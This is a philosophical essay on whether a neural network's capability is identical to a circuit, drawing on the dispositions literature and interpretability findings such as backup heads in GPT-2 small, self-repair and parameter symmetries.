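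Mumford holds that a single state of the glass makes it true both that the glass is fragile and that it has a certain structure. Armstrong similarly allowed that one type of mental state might correspond to an indefinite list of physical types, but he still held that every particular mental state is physical.

Elizabeth Prior, one of the philosophers who proposed the higher-order theory, objected to this appeal to property instances because it is hard to say what would make an instance of one property the same as an instance of another. Suppose an instance is just a thing's having a property at a time. Then instances are identical only if they are instances of the same property. If fragility and the structure are different properties, as a token theorist admits, the glass's being fragile and its having the structure are different instances.

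A token theorist therefore needs another account of instances. One option is to treat instances as basic and types as classes of instances that resemble each other, so that one instance can belong to two classes. Another is to adapt the causal identity principle so that two instances are the same if they belong to the same thing at the same time and have the same token causal role, meaning they would contribute to the same effects in that thing. Because this criterion is relative to a time, it allows for change. If one poison in a vial decays into another, the vial's deadliness can be the first chemical on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The same applies to a circuit that changes during training.

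### A vial with two poisons

The philosopher Niall Paterson argued in 2021 that moving from types to tokens doesn't help, because a single object can have several bases for one disposition at the same time. This is plural realisation. It must involve more than a base with several parts. A lighter needs both fuel and a flint, but neither is enough without the other. By contrast, J. L. Mackie pointed out that cloth can absorb water into its fibres and also hold it in the spaces between them. Paterson's main example is a vial that contains two poisons, A and B, each sufficient to kill. His argument runs as follows:

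1. The vial's deadliness and its containing A belong to one thing at one time and have the same token causal role, so they are the same instance.
2. For the same reason, the vial's deadliness and its containing B are the same instance.
3. Therefore, the vial's containing A and its containing B are the same instance.
4. But they are different instances, because A and B are different chemicals.

This is the argument about the band and the rod again, but now within one object. Paterson considers three replies.

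The most natural proposal is that the vial's deadliness is its containing both poisons, A and B. Paterson objects with a case in which Jones, who is immune to A, dies from B, and Smith, who is immune to B, dies from A. Paterson holds that a conjunction of properties helps to cause something only if each of them does. For example, if a door opens for anything red, a ball's being red and round doesn't cause it to open, because its roundness does nothing. So if the deadliness were the conjunction, A would have helped to kill Jones, but A had no effect on him.

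This principle seems too strict. Some of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit may contribute nothing on a particular sentence, and we would still say that the circuit produced the answer. A token theorist could likewise identify the deadliness with the vial's poisonous contents as a whole, and accept that different parts act on different victims. A type-identity theorist can't give this reply, because a rubber band has no atomic lattice to include, so moving from types to tokens does help if the reply works.

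The immune victims are also a problem for Paterson's first step. The deadliness helps to kill Jones but A does not, so they have different token causal roles, and the criterion doesn't identify them. This removes the contradiction, but the argument remains a serious challenge because the token theorist still has to say which instance the deadliness is. One candidate is the vial's containing at least one of the poisons. Paterson replies that such disjunctive properties don't seem to cause anything, and that anyone who accepts them could have used them to defend type identity in the first place.

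Another reply is that the vial has two instances of deadliness, one identical to its containing A and the other to its containing B. Paterson objects that two instances of deadliness would be of the same type, whereas A and B are not. But token identity implies that an instance can belong to both a dispositional type and a chemical type, so the two instances can share a dispositional type and differ in chemical type. The count is still odd, because filtering out A would remove one of the vial's instances of deadliness and leave it just as deadly to most people.

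The last reply is that the vial has two different dispositions. Paterson thinks that dispositions differ only if their manifestations do. Several strains of the bacterium *E. coli* can cause the same illness although different antibiotics stop them, so on this view a vial of these strains would have one deadly disposition with several bases. Paterson is right that a critic who also distinguished dispositions by their stimuli could have divided elasticity in the same way and kept type identity. The reply is also unattractive for capabilities, because two mechanisms in a network might satisfy the same description of the task, the conditions and the required success.

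### Ablating one route, then both

Ablation stops one base in a network from acting, as immunity does in the story of the vial. If the experimenter overrides a component's output during a run without changing the weights, the ablation is a mask, like packing around a glass. But it masks only one base, so the network may still manifest the disposition through another.

Suppose a network can name the capitals of 50 countries. Guessing among those capitals would score about 2%. The figures in this table are invented.

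| | Route 2 working | Route 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1 working** | 96% | 94% |
| **Route 1 ablated** | 93% | 3% |

Ablating route 1 lowers performance by three percentage points and ablating route 2 lowers it by two, but ablating both lowers it by 93. Someone who tried only the single ablations would conclude that neither route matters much, and would expect a loss of about five points from ablating both. Each route is a base for the skill, given the rest of the network, so ablating one has little effect while the other is intact.

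If the routes were instead successive stages of one process, ablating either would destroy the skill, and ablating both would do little further damage. The results for Pythia 1B were closer to this pattern, since removing either of its two proposed routes did serious harm. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in six models by ablating five induction heads, then the rest of their group, and then the whole group. It treats a difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects as the sign of redundancy. However, the direction of the difference matters, because ablating redundant routes together does more damage than that sum, while ablating successive stages together does less.

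An experimenter can also start from the damaged network and restore one route at a time. In the table, restoring route 1 raises the score from 3% to 94%, a gain of 91 points, although ablating it in the intact network cost only three. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the two measurements are related in interchange interventions. The effect of disrupting a component in a normal run equals the effect of restoring it in a disrupted run, plus an interaction term. For route 1, the term is

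$$96 - 94 - 93 + 3 = -88,$$

and 91 − 88 = 3. They found that a negative interaction similarly hides the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring components one at a time has the opposite weakness. It gave almost no effect for the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which matter only when other heads are working too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends combining both directions, and attributes much of the incompleteness of published circuits to redundant routes.

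### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name-movers, they ablated all the known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads still ablated and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer. Four closely resembled name-movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

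A circuit can pass a test of sufficiency while leaving out backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without them, and its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the whole network's. They therefore proposed a further test, completeness, which requires a circuit and the full network to respond alike when the experimenter removes the same heads from both. If a network has two identical routes and the circuit includes only one, ablating that route disables the circuit but not the network.

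McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger, seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer. Compensation was strongest when they replaced the output of a middle layer, with changes in later layers restoring about 70% of the lost score.

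Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which sometimes contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which tended to lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation was of this second kind. An MLP that lowers the answer's score less is not another mechanism for finding the answer, so self-repair by itself doesn't establish plural realisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. For many heads in later layers, self-repair restored some of the lost effect, but rarely all of it.

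### A spare mechanism or a counterweight

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used an automatic method to find the backups in GPT-2 small. For every other head, they compared the effect of ablating it before and after removing the three name-movers, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. With the strongest standard method for estimating a head's importance from the intact network alone, the figure was about 67%. Ranking the heads by how much they attend to the right name from the final word gave about 96% without any ablation, but this requires knowing in advance what name-movers do. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network, even when its activation and the effect of ablating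 it are known.

Removing the name-movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, although their direct contribution had been about 2.52. Other heads compensated for most of the loss. About half of the compensation came from the eight documented backups, whose direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. Slightly more came from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution rose from −0.77, which counted against the right answer, to 0.39.

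Gong and colleagues then held the backups at their normal outputs while the name-movers were missing, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps preserve the ability. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Redundant routes should produce this pattern, but the effect is much weaker here than in the invented table, where the loss of 93 points is almost 19 times the sum of the separate losses.

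Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, deny that components switch on to repair damage. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose, $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it has its value for the opposite verdict. Within this range, they found that a later unit's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

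$$E(\lambda) = own + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here *own* is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Suppose *own* is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. The unit contributes −0.3 in the normal run and 0.2 when the core is neutral. It follows the same rule in both cases, though an experimenter who measured only these two points might think it had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

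Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The experiments by Gong and colleagues also fit this description, although they call the backups dormant. When they weakened the name-movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

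A steady response doesn't rule out a second base, because the second base may always be partly active and contribute more as the first weakens, like a backup generator that always runs slowly and speeds up as the mains voltage drops. The remaining components count as a second base if they can produce the right answer by themselves, given the rest of the network. A component that only suppressed the right answer less as the others weakened could also keep the response steady, but it would fail this test. The remaining components in GPT-2 small pass it, since the network still clearly prefers the right name without its name-movers.

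In other apparent cases of redundancy, each component supplies only part of the effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on questions about images that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, the experimenters ablated a group of 21 heads that favour the general-knowledge answer. In 85.5% of the examples where this changed the model's prediction, ablating any one head alone would not have changed it. Yet single ablations still reduced the general-knowledge answer's lead, so each head contributed to the effect and none was sufficient. Counting only changed predictions can therefore make such heads look redundant.

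Some abilities may have no backup mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for the concept of animacy in four models, then searched again. The new circuits recovered almost none of the original behaviour. The second search would probably have found a compact backup, though it could have missed one spread over many weak connections.

### Why training produces redundancy

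A mechanism that makes no difference until another fails seems to waste a network's capacity. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed such backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so favors networks that don't depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues claim to have disproved this, because they found self-repair in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

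*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives indirect evidence that dropout encourages redundancy. In small networks trained on parity tasks, higher dropout rates reduced the effective number of features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. The proposed explanation is that dropout makes a network store each feature in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. The experiment measured features but did not test whether one mechanism could replace another.

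For models trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in versions of their models without instruction training, so the cause must lie in the original training on text.

Wang and colleagues also suggest more simply that parts with different uses may do the same thing on a narrow task, even though training is unlikely to produce two parts that do the same thing on all text. This fits the variety among the eight backups. A head that copies the subjects of clauses presumably developed because it helps with other sentences, and it happens to help with some of these. If so, whether a network has several sufficient mechanisms depends partly on how narrowly we describe the capability, because two mechanisms that are equally good at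 sentences about Mary and John may differ on everything else.

### Which structure is the ability?

In GPT-2 small, the name-movers and the backups rely on the same earlier heads for information about which name to exclude, so the spare mechanism covers only the last step. It still creates a problem for token identity. A base has to be sufficient for the ability, and two structures are candidates. One consists of the earlier heads and the name-movers, and the other consists of the earlier heads, the backups and whatever else compensates for the loss of the name-movers. Each also includes the MLPs it needs. The candidates overlap but are different structures, and there seems to be no good reason to identify the ability with one rather than the other.

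The token theorist's best answer is to identify the capability with both mechanisms together, as with the vial's contents. Wang and colleagues similarly include name-movers and backups in one circuit. They count a head as part of the circuit if removing some set of other heads would make that head matter. A head can then belong to the base without contributing every time, just as poison A belongs to the vial's deadly contents although it did nothing to Jones.

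But suppose someone permanently deleted the name-movers. The combined structure would no longer exist, yet the network could still do the task. The token theorist would have to say that the network had lost one instance of the ability and acquired another, as when training gradually replaces a circuit, although this time nobody would have added anything to the network. The higher-order theorist can say that the network kept its ability.

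## Whether a circuit is a categorical base

The name-movers, their backups and the S-inhibition heads are all named for what they do. The S-inhibition heads, for example, reduce attention to the subject of the clause. Chemists, by contrast, can describe the structure of glass by listing which atoms it contains and how they are arranged. Armstrong wanted the base of a disposition to be a categorical property of that kind. A circuit isn't such a base if it is only a collection of facts about what parts of a network would do.

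### Parts that have roles

The role descriptions are dispositional in a strict sense. To check that the name-movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues gave each head a copy score, which measures what would happen if the head attended only to a single name. The name-movers divide their attention among several words in ordinary sentences, so a copy score is evidence for the conditional that if the head attended to a name, it would raise that name's logit. The two heads that lower the right answer's logit have a similar disposition in reverse. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' copying weights, the name was among the top five candidates in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Backup heads are even named for what they would do if other heads were missing, which never happens in normal use.

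The name-movers can also be labeled by position rather than role, as heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero. If further training gave one of them a different role, it would keep its label but would no longer be a name-mover. Still, the dispositional description is the one that helps us understand the circuit, because someone who knew only the positions would know where to intervene but nothing about how the network finds the right name.

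A circuit can still be a base, because the 1982 definition allows a base to be a disposition. But finding one may not gain us much, since we began with one disposition and now have several. Similarly, saying that each of opium's ingredients has its own dormitive virtue would not explain why opium has one.

### Cummins on simpler capacities

Robert Cummins answered this kind of doubt in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argued that we can explain a complex capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities and the way they are organised. On a car assembly line, for example, one worker fits a wheel and another tightens the bolts. If we know what each worker can do and in what order they do it, we understand how the factory can produce cars, even though we have described only capacities and their arrangement.

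According to Cummins, such an analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a complex way. The account of the indirect-object circuit does fairly well by these standards. Detecting a repeated word and copying a word are both simpler than working out who receives a drink, and neither has anything to do with giving. The organisation also matters, because a name-mover copies whatever it attends to, and the network gets the right answer only because earlier heads have directed the name-mover's attention.

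By contrast, we could analyse a network that has memorised 10,000 sums as having 10,000 capacities, each to answer one sum. This analysis is informative because it rules out carrying digits, but the capacities are all of one kind and have hardly any organisation. Analysing opium into dormitive ingredients is even worse, because each ingredient has the same capacity we wanted to explain.

Cummins didn't require the simpler capacities to belong to separate parts. A cook can follow a recipe without having one part that stirs and another that measures. The three steps for finding an indirect object (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the one that remains) are by themselves an analysis of this kind. Wang and colleagues also claim that particular attention heads carry out particular steps in GPT-2 small. Another network might follow the same steps but divide them among its parts differently.

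A part's role also depends on which capacity we are analysing. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, but in the indirect-object circuit they signal that a name has been repeated. Both descriptions are true of the same heads, but neither covers everything the heads would do.

Analysis into simpler capacities has to stop somewhere. We could explain why a name-mover head copies the name it attends to by dividing the copying into simpler steps, but at some point we have to say what about the head makes it work this way, and the obvious answer is its weights.

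### Different weights, same outputs

Weights look more like a categorical property than roles do, because one can list their values without mentioning any input or output. However, many different sets of values can give a network exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose that a small network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This task is known as exclusive or, or XOR. The network's hidden units, which lie between its inputs and its output, use a rule called ReLU that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Two units are enough:

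$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

If both inputs are 0, both units and the output are 0. If one input is 1, then $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

There are two easy ways to change these weights without changing the output. One is to swap the hidden units, along with their connections. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its output weight by $c$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the two changes cancel. The table shows the results, with $c = 10$ for the unit that computes $h_2$.

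| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Activations when both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) | ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | 2 and 1 |
| Swapped | ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) | ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) | $-2h_1 + h_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Scaled | ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) | ReLU($10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10$) | $h_1 - 0.2h_2$ | 2 and 10 |

The three networks give the same output for every input, including inputs other than 0 and 1. Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and $c$ can be any positive number, so even a small network has infinitely many equivalents. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that swapping works whatever rule the units use, but scaling doesn't work for common alternatives to ReLU such as sigmoid and tanh. Scaling also fails for the smoothed version of ReLU in GPT-2 small's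 MLPs.

Attention heads have their own equivalents, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe. A head decides how much to attend to each position by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for the other one (the key). Two matrices of weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce these lists. For any invertible matrix $g$, one can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q g^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_K g^{\mathsf T}$, and the comparison will come out the same, because

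$$(W_Q g^{-1})(W_K g^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}.$$

If an ability were identical to its base, and its base were the exact list of weights, these networks would all have different abilities. That would be absurd for the swapped network, which differs from the original only in which unit we number first. By Polger and Shapiro's test, the differences between the networks don't count as multiple realisation, because they play no part in getting the right answer.

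A better proposal is that the base consists of what all the equivalent networks have in common. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) relies on a similar principle. If a quantity changes when we alter the weights without altering the function, it belongs to that choice of weights and not to the learned function. In the XOR example, the size of the scaled unit's activation changes in this way, but the product of a weight going into the unit and the weight coming out of it does not, since 1 × (−2) and 10 × (−0.2) are both −2. Wang and colleagues describe attention heads by products like $W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$, so their account of the circuit already leaves out many differences that don't affect the output.

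Ablation also gives the same results in all three XOR networks. If we set the unit that computes $h_2$ to zero, the output is $x_1 + x_2$ in every case. But adding 1 to the unit's activation lowers the output by 2 in the original network and by 0.2 in the scaled one. The networks would also respond differently to further training. On Shoemaker's principle, the original and scaled networks therefore have different bases, even though their outputs never differ in normal use.

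The number of units in a circuit can change too. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to enlarge a network without changing what it computes. One can add a unit whose output weight is zero, or duplicate a unit and halve the output weight of both copies. If we duplicate the second unit of the XOR network, each copy gets an output weight of −1. When both inputs are 1, the network's output is then 1 instead of 0 if we ablate a single copy, whereas it was 2 when we ablated the original unit. Two networks can therefore compute the same function by the same method with circuits of different sizes, which is another reason not to identify an ability with a minimal set of components.

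Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, investigated how far such changes can mislead someone who studies a network's internal activity. They trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that computed different functions. They then compared which pairs of inputs produced similar activity in the hidden layer. These patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated between larger networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions. This is because a larger network can contain units that affect the pattern but cancel each other out in the output or contribute nothing to it.

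These results are for networks with a single hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a function leaves only one possible pattern, in which each feature's prominence matches its contribution to the output. Many training methods penalise large weights, so trained networks may be less varied than is mathematically possible.

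It is also unclear whether weights are categorical at all. A connection with a weight of −2 multiplies whatever passes along it by −2, so its weight describes what it would do. The number does nothing by itself, and if another program read the same file in a different order, the result would be a different network or no working network. Whatever makes the connection multiply by −2 must be in the machine that stores the number and acts on it.

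### Numbers and machines

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a model is an abstract, mathematical object and not a machine, for two reasons. First, machine learning systems approximate functions, and we usually want to understand the function's behaviour. Second, they are software, which many philosophers regard as a specification and not as any particular computer that follows it. A computer with a faulty chip may give an output that the specification doesn't allow, so the computer and the specification can't be the same thing.

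If Buijsman is right, a circuit in a model can't be a causal base, because it is an abstract object and abstract objects don't cause anything. He accepts that a causal process takes place on the chip, but denies that we are explaining this process when we explain a model's output. On his view, we explain the output by showing what it depends on. An experimenter who ablates a head learns that the output would have been different if the head's contribution had been, and this can be true even if nothing in the model is a cause.

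The difficulty with this view, which Buijsman discusses, is that mathematical dependence often runs in both directions. We explain a network's output by its input and not the other way round, but we can also calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output. So the output determines a particular input almost as well as the reverse. Buijsman's solution is to appeal to the order of the steps, since a computer running the network has to process the input before it can produce an output.

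This solution gives a defender of causal bases most of what they need. If explanations get their direction from what happens in computers, it seems natural to say that the causes are in computers too, and that the mathematics describes them. This also fits the experiments better. When Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output, a program overwrote numbers in a computer's memory, and the new state of the memory led to different scores. A mathematical function can't be changed in this way. Once the weights and the input are fixed, arithmetic determines what each head contributes, and the result could not have been different. Buijsman borrows a theory of impossible worlds to make sense of supposing that it was, but no such theory is needed to make sense of overwriting a computer's memory.

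On this reply, the disposition belongs to a computer that stores the network. The causal base is a physical state of the computer, and the circuit is a description that this state fits, much as a metal plate fits the description "triangular". Two computers with different chips may store the same network in physically different ways, so the circuit itself can have several realisations.

Buijsman is still right that "GPT-2 small" isn't usually the name of a particular machine. We can understand statements about it like statements about a model of car. A design can't drive, but a model of car can reach 200 kilometres an hour because cars of that design can if nothing is wrong with them. Similarly, GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects because computers that run it correctly are disposed to do so. If one computer fails because of a damaged chip, that is a fact about the computer, not about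 GPT-2 small.

### Is there anything categorical at the bottom?

A common type of computer memory stores each bit as the presence or absence of an electric charge. Physicists describe charge by what charged things do, such as attracting or repelling each other. So when we look for a capability's base in a computer's physical state, we find charge, which also appears to be a disposition.

Some philosophers think there must be something categorical further down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quiddistically Different Worlds, Irremediable Ignorance, and Regress of Powers* sets out one argument for this, a regress. Suppose that all properties are dispositions. To say what a disposition is, we have to mention its manifestation, in which something acquires a property. But that property is a disposition too, so we have to mention its manifestation, and so on without end or in a circle.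 Armstrong complained that in such a world things would change their properties while "never taking a journey from potency to act".

Simon Blackburn gave a version of the regress in terms of possible situations. When we call a glass fragile, we are saying what happens in other possible situations where someone strikes it. If those situations also contain only dispositions, then what is true in them depends on what happens in still other situations, and we never reach one where something is true regardless of what happens in others.

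Alexander Bird replies that a pattern of dispositions can be enough to determine which disposition is which. In a world with only three properties, for example, the manifestation of A might be that something acquires B, that of B that something acquires C, and that of C that something acquires B. We can tell the three apart even though each is described only by its relation to the others, because no disposition leads to A, two lead to B and one leads to C. E. J. Lowe and R. D. Ingthorsson reject this reply. It does seem to leave something out, since Blackburn could accept that the pattern distinguishes the three properties and still ask what it is for anything to have one of them.

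Physics provides a counterargument. As far as anyone can tell, electrons have no parts, so their charge can't be due to how their parts are arranged. Many philosophers conclude that charge is a bare disposition, one with no base distinct from itself. If they are right, the search for categorical bases fails in fundamental physics, where it ought to end.

Neil Williams objects that this conclusion goes further than the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that a particle without parts can still have categorical properties, and these could ground its dispositions. Physicists don't mention such properties because they learn about particles by bombarding them and observing how they react, which would reveal only dispositions in any case. Hoffman also allows for a base without parts, since he counts an object's essential properties, as well as its structure,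 among its intrinsic characteristics. But a property we could detect only through its effects would explain little. Williams shows that physics doesn't establish that there are bare dispositions, but he has to rely on metaphysical arguments to show that there are none.

C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that every property is both dispositional and qualitative, where "qualitative" means much the same as "categorical". Being spherical, for example, is both a way of being shaped and a power to roll. Armstrong objected that it is hard to see how one property could be both. Martin replied that the dispositional and the qualitative are identical with each other and with the property itself, but this restates the view and hardly explains it.

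Hiddleston (2017), in *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, gives a clearer account of how a single property might be both dispositional and categorical. One feature of a 1-kilogram mass is that it is twice a mass of 500 grams. Another is that anything with this mass accelerates at 1 metre per second squared under a net force of 1 newton. These are features of the mass, not extra properties of the object, so the object needs only one property, which plays a dispositional role without a further property to ground it. Hiddleston thinks that most properties of scientific interest lie between the purely dispositional and the purely categorical. A connection weight of −2 could be like this. It is greater than −3 and ten times −0.2, and it also makes the connection multiply by −2.

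The results about GPT-2 small would be the same whichever of these views is correct. If charge has a hidden categorical nature, that nature makes no difference to how memory chips work, so the name-movers would copy names with or without it. The regress doesn't undermine Cummins's kind of explanation either. We describe the S-inhibition heads by their effect on the name-movers and the name-movers by their effect on the scores, but the chain ends with the scores, which determine which word appears on the screen. We also can't tell from any of these views whether two networks use the same method.

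The dispute matters more for Armstrong's form of type identity, which requires the base to be categorical. If charge is a bare disposition, even a complete physical account of a computer won't include such a base. One could still identify a capability with an organised set of simpler dispositions. Martin and Heil's view would also remove one possible objection to type identity, that a disposition and its base must differ because only the disposition is dispositional. It wouldn't answer the objection that two networks with different circuits can share a capability, because the circuits would still be different. The questions about equivalent weights and about hardware matter more in practice, because they affect which differences between networks an experimenter should count and whether a circuit causes anything.

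### Keys, tokenizers and tools

Lewis required a disposition's base to be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. Shoemaker described a key that seems to be a counterexample. The key is disposed to open his front door, but it would lose this disposition if somebody changed the lock, even though the key itself had not changed.

One reply is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever happens to the door. McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Her examples include weight and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon without any change inside her body, and a town can become less vulnerable to floods because another town builds a dam upstream. It would be strange to say that weight and vulnerability aren't real dispositions.

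The roles of attention heads are extrinsic in the same way. To calculate a head's copy score, Wang and colleagues used representations of names from the network's first layer and converted the head's output into scores with the network's own final weights. A head moved into a network that represented names differently would keep its weights but would probably no longer copy names. It is a name-mover because of the network around it, just as the key opens the front door because of the lock. The circuit can still be part of the network's base, since the surroundings that a head needs are inside the network, but the 26 heads wouldn't have their roles by themselves.

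A whole network's capability can also depend on something outside the network. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into a series of numbers, and GPT-2 small uses each number to look up an entry in a table of weights. If someone reassigned the tokenizer's numbers at random, the sentence about Mary and John would reach the network as the numbers for a string of unrelated words, and the network would fail at the task even though none of its weights had changed.

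We could say, as with the key, that the network's real disposition is to respond in certain ways to certain series of numbers. It has this disposition whatever the tokenizer does. This account is enough for most research on circuits, because experimenters don't change the tokenizer while they work. But the numbers have nothing to do with giving drinks unless they stand for words, so it is odd to call this narrower disposition an ability to identify indirect objects. That description seems to apply to the network only together with a suitable tokenizer.

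The format of a prompt calls for different treatment because it arrives with the question, so we can include it in the stimulus. Developers often train a chat model on conversations in which special markers show where each message begins, and without the markers the model may give much worse answers. We can say that the model is disposed to answer well when a question comes in that format. The base of this disposition can lie wholly in the weights.

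Tools are harder because they perform part of the task. Suppose a model answers 99% of long multiplications correctly with a calculator program and 20% without one. We could include the calculator in the stimulus too and say that the model is disposed to answer correctly when a calculator is available. That is true, but if we treated every tool this way, we would have to say that a person who can't swim is able to cross a lake, given a ferry. We could also call the model's capability extrinsic, like the safety of the town that someone else's dam protects from floods. Or we could attribute the capability to the combined system, whose base includes the calculator.

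Cummins's method naturally explains how the combined system works. The model recognises that a question requires multiplication, writes a request, and copies the result into its answer, while the calculator multiplies. A researcher who searched the model for a multiplication circuit might find one that accounts for the 20%, but it wouldn't explain the other right answers. The base of those answers within the model would be whichever components write the requests and copy the results.

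## What finding a circuit establishes

Suppose that researchers find a circuit, K, and show that it produces network N's success at task T. They might draw four conclusions:

1. N has the capability to do T.
2. The capability is K.
3. Any other network that contains K has the capability too.
4. Any network that doesn't contain K lacks the capability.

A developer who knew the circuit behind a dangerous skill in one model might search the next model for it. The developer would want to know whether the circuit's presence meant that the new model had the skill, and whether its absence meant that the model was safe.

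The table shows what each theory implies, assuming K is the whole base in N. Kind-restricted identity is the view of Lewis and Kim, who identify a disposition with its base separately for each kind of thing.

| Conclusion | Type identity | Kind-restricted identity | Token identity | Higher-order theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N has the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The capability is K | Yes | Yes, within N's kind | No, but N's instance of it is N's instance of K | No, K realises it |
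| Another network with K has the capability | Yes | Yes, within N's kind | Yes, if K works there | Yes, if K works there |
| A network without K lacks the capability | Yes | Yes, within N's kind | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

All four theories imply that N has the capability, and that another network of N's kind has it too if it contains K and K works there as it does in N.

### What N is able to do

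Every theory in the table accepts that a thing with a working base has the disposition, so we can conclude that N has the capability without deciding what capabilities are. It is harder to say which capability N has. The circuit in GPT-2 small favours the name that occurs only once. If we called this the ability to identify who receives the drink, we would expect the network to succeed on sentences that repeat both names, but it often fails on them.

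Knowing the circuit therefore helps us describe the capability, even when tests have already shown that the network usually succeeds. Tests can also help us find the circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to treating the study of behaviour as a separate and perhaps inferior alternative to the study of mechanisms. They point out that, on many philosophical accounts, scientists looking for a mechanism begin by describing what they want it to explain. They recommend recording odd behaviour in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because these can indicate which algorithm a network uses. The Pizza method's trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle is one such pattern. On their account, researchers describe what the network does, look for a mechanism, and revise the description if the mechanism doesn't fit it,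 rather than inferring a capability from a circuit alone.

A network's mistakes matter here as much as its successes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits for the indirect-object task and several others. Circuits found by hand, and those found by most automatic methods, reproduced a network's right answers much better than its particular wrong ones. Suppose N gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and K alone would get those 80 and another 10 right. Something outside K must then contribute to 10 of N's mistakes, and we would overestimate N if we credited it with everything K could do.

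### Whether the capability is K

No experiment on N can settle whether its capability is K or a further property that K realises, because the theories predict the same observations of N. But experiments can show that a particular circuit is a poor candidate for being or realising the capability.

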